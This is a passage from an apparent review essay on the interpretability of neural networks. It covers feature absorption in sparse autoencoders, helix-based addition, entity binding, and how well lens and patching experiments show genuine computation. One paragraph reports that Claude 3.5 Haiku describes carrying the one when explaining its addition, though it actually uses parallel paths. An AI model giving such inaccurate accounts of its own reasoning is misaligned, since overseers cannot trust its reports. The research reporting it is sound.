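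This answer is reasonable for these networks, but they are a narrow basis for a general claim. Each was trained to draw one picture, so its training did little to favor learning that skulls are symmetric. The evolved network is also an unusual standard of comparison, because people had selected its ancestors partly for producing interesting variations. Changing a weight is also a different test from changing an activation, because a network could keep two properties in separate activation subspaces even if most changes to its weights would disturb both.

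### What the hypothesis implies for language models

For language models, the hypothesis is still a conjecture based mostly on behaviour. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as clear evidence that the model used different procedures for the two sums. But it could also have used one procedure with a poorer encoding of the numbers in the second case. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, which could mean that it had either a unified procedure or more separate ones.

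That ambiguity makes the hypothesis hard to test from a model's outputs alone. If a network trained to draw the skull can reproduce it perfectly and still have a fractured representation, then a language model's good answers aren't evidence against fracture. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still disagree when someone intervenes on them.

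Later work on the picture networks suggests that gradient descent doesn't always prevent orderly parts from forming. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, trained new weights, and got some symmetric features. They also had some success with ordinary wiring when they repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343. Three standard ways of removing the same number of weights didn't work, and the result depended on choosing the right number of layers. Their score is the share of weights that can be changed while an image model still recognizes the picture. A weight with no effect would also raise the score, so the score alone is weak evidence of orderly parts.

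In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training instead. A second, smaller network learns to compress the first network's activations, and the training penalizes the first network when they are hard to compress. In the best runs, a network trained to draw a butterfly had more symmetric neurons, though the results varied with the random starting weights. Two of the coauthors, Lehman and Stanley, helped propose the original hypothesis.

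The method also helped small transformers learn division modulo 97. These models fit their training problems quickly but take much longer to solve new ones. With the best version of the method, they reached 99% accuracy on new problems after a median of 8,000 steps, compared with 98,000 under standard training. Sheppard and colleagues attribute the gain to more regular representations. But an untrained, random compressor reduced the median to 33,000 steps in one version of the test, so part of the benefit may come from limiting how much the activations can vary.

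Shai and colleagues say their results are a reason for optimism about representations. The two sets of experiments are compatible. The transformers had to predict new sequences in which the five processes kept appearing in different combinations, so separating the processes helped. The skull network had to reproduce a fixed set of points, which it could do without using the symmetry.

*Beyond Language* (2026) compared five language models' activations for the same concepts in different formats, including ordinary language and mathematical notation. Across formats, probes picked the correct concept out of 18 up to 60.3% of the time, compared with 5.6% by chance. But similarity between activations depended much more on format (a correlation of 0.43 to 0.53) than on concept (at most 0.20). The concept signal grew with model size. These results are some evidence that the activations contain a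 component shared across formats and a large component specific to each format.

### Features that split and absorb one another

Sparse autoencoders can be used to look for a model's independent parts because they describe each activation as a sum of a few features. However, the features they learn depend on the autoencoder's size. A small autoencoder may have one feature for a general category where a larger one has several for its subtypes, which researchers call feature splitting.

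*A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes a related failure. An autoencoder had a feature that seemed to mean "this word starts with S", but it stayed inactive on some words that start with S, such as "short". The feature for "short" had absorbed the information about the first letter.

This happens because the autoencoder's training penalises the total strength of its features. Suppose the model represents "short" as s + t, where s stands for the initial S, t stands for the word, and both are directions of length 1 at right angles. Describing this with two features takes a total strength of 2, while a single feature along s + t takes only √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the merged feature, even though the model has kept the two parts separate.

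Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that features can also be broken down further. They trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and it split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So even when an autoencoder finds a single feature for a combination, the model may represent the parts separately, and a longer list of features isn't necessarily closer to the units the model uses.

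### Parts with more than one dimension

An independent part doesn't have to be a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that some models place the days of the week around a circle, and the months of the year around another. If Monday is day 0, day k is at roughly

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

A day's two coordinates on the circle can't vary independently, because their squares always add up to 1. Changing only one usually moves the activation off the circle, to a point that doesn't represent any day. It is therefore more natural to treat the whole circle as one part, with moving forward two days as a rotation. Engels and colleagues edited this circular representation in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, and the answers changed accordingly.

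This fits Shai and colleagues' results, in which each hidden process had its own two-dimensional subspace. Sheppard and colleagues also treat such circles as a sign that language models have learned good representations of these topics. A researcher who expected one direction per property would find two entangled coordinates here and miss that together they form a fairly tidy representation.

### Who lives where

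A model that represents parts separately also needs some way to bind related parts together. If it simply added up the features for the four names in "Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Bangkok," the sum would be the same for "Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob lives in Paris."

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models add matching tags to the activations. In simplified form:

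activation at "Alice" = f(Alice) + b₁

activation at "Paris" = g(Paris) + b₁′

Bob and Bangkok get the tags b₂ and b₂′. The model finds Alice's city by matching her tag to the corresponding city tag. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped only the tags on the two people, the models answered with each person's city swapped. Swapping the tags on the cities as well restored the original answers. This is good evidence for factoring, because an edit can change who lives where without changing the representation of any person or city.

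*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) complicates this account. It found that models rely partly on an item's position in the list, but that position becomes unreliable for items in the middle. The models then also use the identity of the item's partner, or a direct pointer to the item they need to retrieve. Binding is therefore separate from the things it binds, but several mechanisms carry it out. These mechanisms are redundant but not quite fractured in Kumar and colleagues' sense, since they combine to answer the same question.

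### Changing one property and leaving the rest

The clearest way to test whether two properties are separate is to move one of them into a context where it serves a different purpose. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) does this with lists such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," which Gemma 2 27B should continue with "Ottawa". The model could first identify Oshawa's country, which the text never mentions, and then recall that country's capital.

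The experiment copied the output of two attention heads from a prompt about the telephone code of a university's country into a prompt about the capital of a city's country. If the heads carry only the answer to the first prompt, the model should favour a telephone code. If they carry the country by itself, the model should name the capital of the university's country, which answers neither prompt. This capital rose from a typical rank in the hundreds or thousands to the top ten in at least 73% of cases, and to first in more than 40%.

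The model therefore represents the country at least partly separately from the kind of place used to identify it and the kind of answer required. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma had a weaker, noisier form of the same mechanism.

Other properties are harder to separate. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether methods for editing Llama 2 7B could change one attribute of something, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its continent or language. The method that worked best was trained both to change the chosen attribute and to preserve the rest. A method trained only to change the country may find a direction that also changes other attributes.

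Side effects aren't always a sign of entanglement, however. If Paris were in Japan, its continent would be different and its main language might be too, so a model that updates these after an edit could be sensibly inferring them from a separate representation of the country. Edits can also have too few effects: *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) found that editing a fact in a model's weights often fails to change other facts that follow from it. To interpret a side effect, we first have to decide which properties should change together.

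### The wrong units for a sudoku board

A representation can also look entangled because the researcher has divided the situation into the wrong parts. One example is a small transformer trained on 2.7 million sudoku puzzles. Each training example listed the given digits and then a solving program's moves, including its wrong guesses. The trained model filled in 97.5% of new grids correctly.

The model seems to represent the Sudoku board as a set of facts about rows, columns and three-by-three boxes, rather than about individual cells. Probes for whether a digit appears anywhere in a given row, column or box made no errors, while linear probes for which digit a filled cell contains had an average AUC of 0.983. The errors on filled cells are surprising, since the text has just listed those digits.

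These facts don't determine what is in each cell. Suppose the only 5s are in row 1, column 1 and row 2, column 4. Moving them to row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 1 leaves the same rows, columns and boxes with a 5 in them, so no probe could distinguish the two boards using these facts alone. Solving the puzzle hardly requires distinguishing them, because a digit can go in an empty cell if it is missing from that cell's row, column and box. Linear probes predicted perfectly which digits could still go in a cell.

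The same change of units explains why the directions for different cells overlap. Suppose the direction for "a 2 could go here" is the sum of three equally long, perpendicular directions, one each for the cell's row, column and box. Two cells that share one of these units should then have a cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both directions to length 1) of 1/3, and two that share a box and a row or column should have 2/3. In one example, the measured values were 0.29 for a shared row or column, 0.36 for a shared box, and 0.68 for both. Most of the overlap that makes the directions look entangled therefore comes from the rows, columns and boxes the cells share.

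Edits suggest that the model uses this record. In one puzzle, it gave a very high probability to an 8 in row 2, column 6. Subtracting the direction for an 8 in row 2 made it favour other digits in the same cell, so it may select the digit partly separately from the cell. A similar edit in a harder position had messier effects, including a prediction of a 4 in the wrong column. A fuller test would check whether such an edit rules out the digit throughout the row without affecting other rows.

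Othello-GPT's board was also easier to read once the labels were "mine" and "yours". But a poor choice of units can't explain every failure to find independent parts, and a researcher with enough freedom to choose units could make almost any representation look factored. Rows, columns and boxes are a fair choice because they come from the rules of Sudoku and simple probes can find them. Kumar and colleagues searched for better units in the trained skull network but found no comparable order, which is some evidence that the fault there lies in the network. For most of what a language model represents, no known rules specify the right units, and Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't yet distinguish a fractured representation from a good one that looks strange to people.

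## Whether the evidence shows genuine internal computation

A model could store the 7 and the 2 in tidy, separate subspaces and still get 14 some other way. To conclude that it adds 3 and 4 and then doubles the result, we need five premises:

1. The intermediate value is decodable from the activations.
2. It isn't there merely as a by-product of the input or the answer.
3. Changing it changes the answer as the procedure predicts.
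4. The values appear in the order the procedure needs.
5. The same procedure serves inputs unlike those in training.

If all five hold, the best explanation is usually that the model computes its answer through these steps. This is not proof, because a model can also reach the same answer in a second way.

### From a readable value to a used one

The logit lens needs no training, and it still recovered the value of the bracketed expression in most of the arithmetic problems that Llama 3.2-3B answered correctly. The usual objection to the first premise, that a strong enough probe can recover almost anything, is therefore weak here.

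A harder question is whether the value is only a by-product. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested this well in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch to solve chains of additions and subtractions modulo 23 without writing any steps. One problem starts "a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5", so d is 15. They then copied in activations from altered versions of the problem. One version, "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10", changes the numbers but keeps d at 15, while another, "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 4", changes d to 9.

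Just after the second step, the copied activations had little effect when d was still 15 and a much larger effect when it was 9. The activations there evidently carry the value of d rather than the numbers used to compute it. They can't carry the final answer, because the later steps haven't yet appeared in the text.

Researchers test the third premise by editing the value. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and swapping "spider" for "ant" in its internal representations changes its answer from 8 to 6. The paper also applies a single edit, from France to China, to questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers change correctly. This counts against the explanation that such edits insert the answer directly, for example because the direction for "ant"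 may contain some "6". An edit that only pushed the model towards "Beijing" would get the language and continent wrong.

Such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 trials at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred where the lens had hardly detected the original concept, so the lens's direction may not have matched the model's own encoding.

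### The order of the steps

On "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. This could happen even if the model never used 21 to get 42, because it might compute each value separately from the digits, with 42 taking more layers. The order is therefore evidence of step-by-step computation only if later values depend on earlier ones.

Lin and colleagues tested this dependence by limiting how far back each token could attend. Each step in their problems takes six tokens. With a reach of six tokens, their model could not solve five-step problems at all, but accuracy recovered quickly once the reach extended to the result of the previous step. A model that did all the arithmetic at the end would have to look back about 30 tokens to collect the numbers, so the natural explanation is that each step passes its result to the next.

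A model also needs enough layers to work through steps in order. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) studied GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model with 44 layers that is good at adding two numbers. In the logit lens, the right sum became the top token only around layers 32 to 34 for small numbers, and later still for large ones. On problems with three numbers, such as "75 + 16 − 48", accuracy was at most 12%. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that this is because too few of the numbers reach the last position. A model that finishes its first addition this late would also have few layers left for a second operation.

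### Arithmetic by rules and by rotation

The fifth premise matters most, because a collection of separate rules that each fit some familiar inputs could satisfy the other four on those inputs. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic with such a collection. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 handle problems such as "226 − 68 =".

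In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each middle or late layer (about 1.5% of the total) were enough to produce the answers to arithmetic problems. Most of them respond to a recognizable pattern. One fires when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as the first number being even. The model reaches an answer such as 158 because many neurons each raise its score a little, although no single neuron picks it out.

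Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of these neurons into types of heuristic and then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fit the type, and generally fell less on other problems. This is good evidence that the neurons matter where their patterns apply. The sorting was fairly loose, though, because a neuron counted toward a heuristic if its strongest responses overlapped with the heuristic's pattern by more than 60%. It could also be doing something else.

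Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something more like an algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In these models, the encoding of a number from 0 to 99 works like a position along a line together with the positions of four dials. The dials complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. (A line combined with a circle makes a helix.)

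The model adds two numbers by adding their angles. On the dial with a period of 10, each unit is 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. The total is 432°, or one full turn plus 72°. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. The dial with a period of 100 gives the rough size of the sum.

In GPT-J, attention heads copy both numbers' encodings to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into an encoding of the sum, and later layers convert that into an answer. To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation for a number with a reconstruction from a fitted helix, which uses nine quantities, two for each periodic component and one for the linear component. This raised the right answer's score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full activation. The reconstruction also worked for numbers they had left out when fitting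 the helix, but failed when they fitted the helix to the numbers in a random order.

This is the kind of generality that the fifth premise requires, at least within two-digit addition. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that turns two encodings into the encoding of their sum. The account also fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models, although Llama was the most accurate of the three. On some other tasks, such as integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a generic summary of the activation with the same number of dimensions.

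Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, while the other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the one. Dehaene and colleagues compare this mismatch to the fictitious explanations people give of their own thinking.

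These accounts overlap, since a neuron that responds to even sums could be reading the dial with a period of 2, and one that responds to sums in a certain range could be reading the line. The accounts differ on whether the neurons share one encoding of the sum or each work from the original numbers. In GPT-J, patching in a reconstructed encoding of the sum itself also raised the right answer's score, which suggests that many of its neurons share an encoding. All of these models date from 2021 to 2024, so the results don't show how the most capable models of 2026 add.

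### Whether many rules can amount to a computation

Several rough rules can together determine an answer exactly. Suppose one rule puts the result of 226 − 68 between 150 and 180, and another gives its last digit as 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. A third rule, that the result has a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, leaves only 158. If each rule is right for every pair of numbers, the rules together never give a wrong answer.

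A set of rules like this can grow more slowly than a memorized table. A table of sums needs 10,000 entries for pairs of numbers below 100 and a million for pairs below 1,000. A rule for the last digit needs only 100 entries, one for each pair of last digits, however long the numbers are. The useful question is therefore whether each rule covers inputs the model never saw, and whether the rules still agree on those inputs.

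In 2024, the interpretability researcher jylin04 and colleagues found that Othello-GPT also relies on many local rules. One such rule might be that if the player has just placed a disc on a particular square, and the next square holds an opponent's disc with one of the player's own beyond it, the opponent's disc flips. Nikankin and colleagues accept that heuristics could be enough to predict legal moves on a board reliably, but they doubt that heuristics are enough for arithmetic, where none is likely to cover every possible result.

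The rules are consistent with the evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board, because the model uses them to update that representation. A programmer would write much the same conditions once and apply them to every square. If Othello-GPT instead has a separate copy for each part of the board, an error in one copy will make the model fail only in that part.

### Shortcuts in multi-step problems

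Lin and colleagues trained a model on chains of arithmetic with at most five steps, and it extended its procedure to longer problems, solving 99% of those with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven. But every problem in this experiment listed its steps in the order of calculation.

When the steps came in varying orders, the model instead learned a shortcut of adding up all the numbers with the signs in front of them. This works for "m = 5 − 2, z = m − 1, b = z + 6", because 5 − 2 − 1 + 6 is 8, the value of b. It fails if the middle step is "z = 4 − m". Then m is 3, z is 1 and b is 7, but the shortcut gives 5 − 2 + 4 + 6 = 13, because it ignores the minus sign in front of m.

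Lin and colleagues report the same weakness in large language models that were then state of the art, when the models had to answer without writing out steps. The shortcut is still a calculation, and it works on new numbers as long as no variable comes after a minus sign. But it is not the procedure a researcher would infer from the model's correct answers.

### A model of planets without Newton's law

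Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, approached generality by testing what a trained model could easily learn next. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small amount of data to output the gravitational force on a planet:

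F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The model predicted forces poorly, though it should have learned to predict them easily if it already used them to predict positions. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for a formula that matched the predicted forces in each of five samples of solar systems. The program found a different nonsensical formula each time, such as one in which force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

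The five formulas may exaggerate the problem. A formula search always returns something, so if the predicted forces are mostly noise, it will probably return a different formula for each sample. The size of the force is also hard to work out from positions alone, even for a model that follows Newton's laws exactly. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, which hardly affects its path around a much heavier star. The unknown mass can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas also leave out the distance r, which can be calculated from the positions.

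*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found a more basic fault in the same trained model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other. The best linear read-out of position from the token vectors had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Unless the model stored a better map in a non-linear form, it couldn't calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

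Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on the raw coordinates, adding noise to make the models more stable. They report that models that could attend to a long stretch of the orbit fitted an ellipse to it and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. Models that could attend only to the most recent positions came to represent gravitational forces. This makes sense because, under Newton's laws, the last two positions are enough to predict the next one, while extra points help to fit an ellipse.

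Fitting an ellipse is a real computation and works for orbits the model has never seen. It doesn't help predict forces, so a model that uses it would fail the test of Vafa and colleagues. They also found that when sequence models learn new tasks about Othello, they tend to treat different boards alike if the boards allow the same moves. This is evidence about what the models use for new tasks, but their original predictions could still depend on more of the board, as the edits to Othello-GPT suggest.

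### Computation that word-based readings miss

The evidence so far mostly concerns values that researchers could read. *Verbalizable Representations* also tests which tasks depend on what its lens can read. This is the part of an activation that a small number of the lens's word directions can reproduce, which the paper calls the J-space.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage followed by a question. While it read the question, the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked for the language of the passage, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when given that task, and still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Results were similar for all eight passages,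 even though the lens showed the name of the language about equally often in every task.

The edit changed only the directions that the lens identifies, and most of an activation lies outside them. Claude probably uses another encoding of the language to continue a Spanish text fluently, so the result doesn't show that it can do this without representing the language.

In a related experiment, Claude continued a text and broke its lines at about the right column, which requires some record of how many characters it has written. During this task, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When Claude was asked how long the line was, the lens showed numbers, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When Claude was asked for only the first letter of the count, the swap changed its answer from F to S.

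The count is an intermediate value by any reasonable definition, and the model uses it to break lines, but it never appears in the lens. Failing to find a value with a word-based tool is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't compute it. This limitation may explain why the logit lens missed the bracket's value in some of the sums that Llama 3.2-3B got right.

To test which abilities depend on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at every token position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say, so that they wouldn't simply delete the answer. With the widest band, accuracy on questions that chain two facts fell almost to zero. Sentiment classification, grammar judgements and multiple-choice exam questions were almost unaffected. Scores on translation, summaries and open-ended trivia questions fell well below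 those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once, probably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results in the J-space.

The exam questions are evidence against the idea that the removal simply harms difficult tasks more, because they are harder than much of what failed. But the damage may affect choosing among given options less than producing an answer, which could explain part of the difference between the exam questions and the trivia. The results for two-step questions are more convincing, because swapping individual concepts on these questions also changes the answers in predictable ways.

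### What noise and entanglement do to the argument

Noise and entanglement mostly make the tests less conclusive, without settling what the model does. Interference may be why a lens fails to find a value or an edit fails to change an answer. When an edit does change the answer, it may have done so by also changing an entangled property. But a noisy device can still carry out a procedure, just as a slide rule can multiply even though nobody can read it exactly.

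Noise may explain why models represent numbers as positions on circles when they add. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's encodings of the numbers from 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997. Even with this close fit, the typical error is about 1.6. Adding two such readings gives a typical error of about 2.2, so the sum would round to the right whole number only about 18% of the time. Their test of addition along the line got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%. On a circle that repeats every 10 numbers, neighbouring numbers are a tenth of a turn apart, so a small error is less likely to change the answer.

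If a model's answers are sometimes wrong, the pattern of its errors can help to show whether it has a noisy general procedure or a set of heuristics. The two should differ in several ways:

| | Noisy general procedure | Set of heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Which problems fail | Those with more steps, or with values that are hard to tell apart | Those that the rules don't cover, or where rules conflict |
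| What the wrong answers look like | The right answer to a neighbouring problem | What the misapplied rule gives |
| Same steps, different presentation | Similar error rate | Error rate may jump |
| One more step | Accuracy falls gradually | Accuracy may collapse |

If noise makes a procedure misread a 7 as an 8, its answers should match those it would give if a researcher had changed the 7 to an 8. A model that answers 13 for the chain whose answer is 7 has instead made exactly the mistake that adding up the signed numbers would produce, and it should repeat that mistake every time.

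If each step succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the model solves a k-step problem with probability qᵏ, so accuracy should fall gradually as problems get longer. Lin and colleagues' model got 99% of six-step problems right, which implies that q is about 0.998 and that accuracy on seven-step problems should be 98.8%. Its actual accuracy was below 90%. Constant noise in each step can't explain a drop this large. The model may have had too few layers for longer problems, or its procedure may not extend far beyond the lengths it was trained on.

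GPT-J's errors are harder to interpret. When it gave a wrong number for a two-digit sum, the number was off by exactly 10 more than 70% of the time. Noisy dials would produce this. Suppose the sum is 52 and every dial is off by 20°. The dials with periods of 2 and 5 together determine the last digit, and they still give a 2 because they can be off by up to 90° and 36° respectively before they point to the wrong value. The dial with a period of 100 reads 57.6, because 20° on that dial is 5.6 units. The nearest number ending in 2 is 62, which is 10 too high.

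However, separate rules for the last digit and the rough size would produce the same mistake, so this pattern can't distinguish the two accounts. It does help rule out a third account, in which the model forgets to carry. If that were happening, answers that are 10 too low should be especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference.

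Nikankin and colleagues' data also look more like noise than one might expect from heuristics. They predicted that the model would fail where too few of its heuristics applied, but the problems it got wrong matched more heuristic neurons, on average, than those it got right. When the model was wrong, the neurons together gave the right answer slightly less support. One would expect this if many imprecise signals usually add up to the right answer and sometimes fall short.

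Fractured representations would produce a mixture of the two patterns. If a model had a good procedure for adding stationery and a worse one for adding farm animals, its errors would look like noise within each topic, but its error rate would differ sharply between topics. Each procedure would still be a computation, though the model would not be using the same one for both topics.

### Sceptical and favourable views

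Sceptics and enthusiasts often accept the same experimental results but disagree about how general a procedure must be to count as genuine computation. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models do arithmetic with neither robust algorithms nor memorized answers, and suspect that improving it will require fundamental changes to training and architecture. Vafa and colleagues conclude something similar from their experiments with planetary orbits: a model can predict very well using task-specific heuristics that don't carry over to new tasks. On this view, understanding requires a procedure that keeps working when the task changes.

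Kantamneni and Tegmark see their results as striking evidence that models trained on ordinary text learn real mathematical algorithms. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired the J-space experiments, think the J-space meets one of their two conditions for machine consciousness, that information is available for flexible use throughout the system. They find only preliminary signs of the other, self-monitoring, and they stress that Claude lacks a body and a lasting memory of events. The France and China swaps support their claim about flexible use better than the arithmetic does.

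In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding rather than treating it as a yes-or-no question. A model has conceptual understanding if it forms features that connect the different ways something can appear. It understands the state of the world if it learns how such features are in fact connected and tracks changes. It has principled understanding if it finds a mechanism that connects a collection of facts and no longer relies on memorizing them.

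By this standard, Othello-GPT is a good candidate for the second level because it tracks the board as the game goes on. GPT-J's addition reaches the third level if the rotation account is right, though only for small numbers. Lin and colleagues' model is hard to classify because its shortcut connects many facts, but some of them wrongly.

Beckmann and Queloz also stress that models often run several mechanisms in parallel, and that this makes their understanding very different from ours. But parallel mechanisms are a weak reason to deny that a model computes. A person adding 36 and 59 may remember that 6 and 9 make 15, estimate that the total is a little under 100, and never work through the columns. If understanding addition requires a single procedure that works for numbers of any length, none of these studies has shown that a language model understands it, but many people doing mental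 arithmetic would not meet that standard either.
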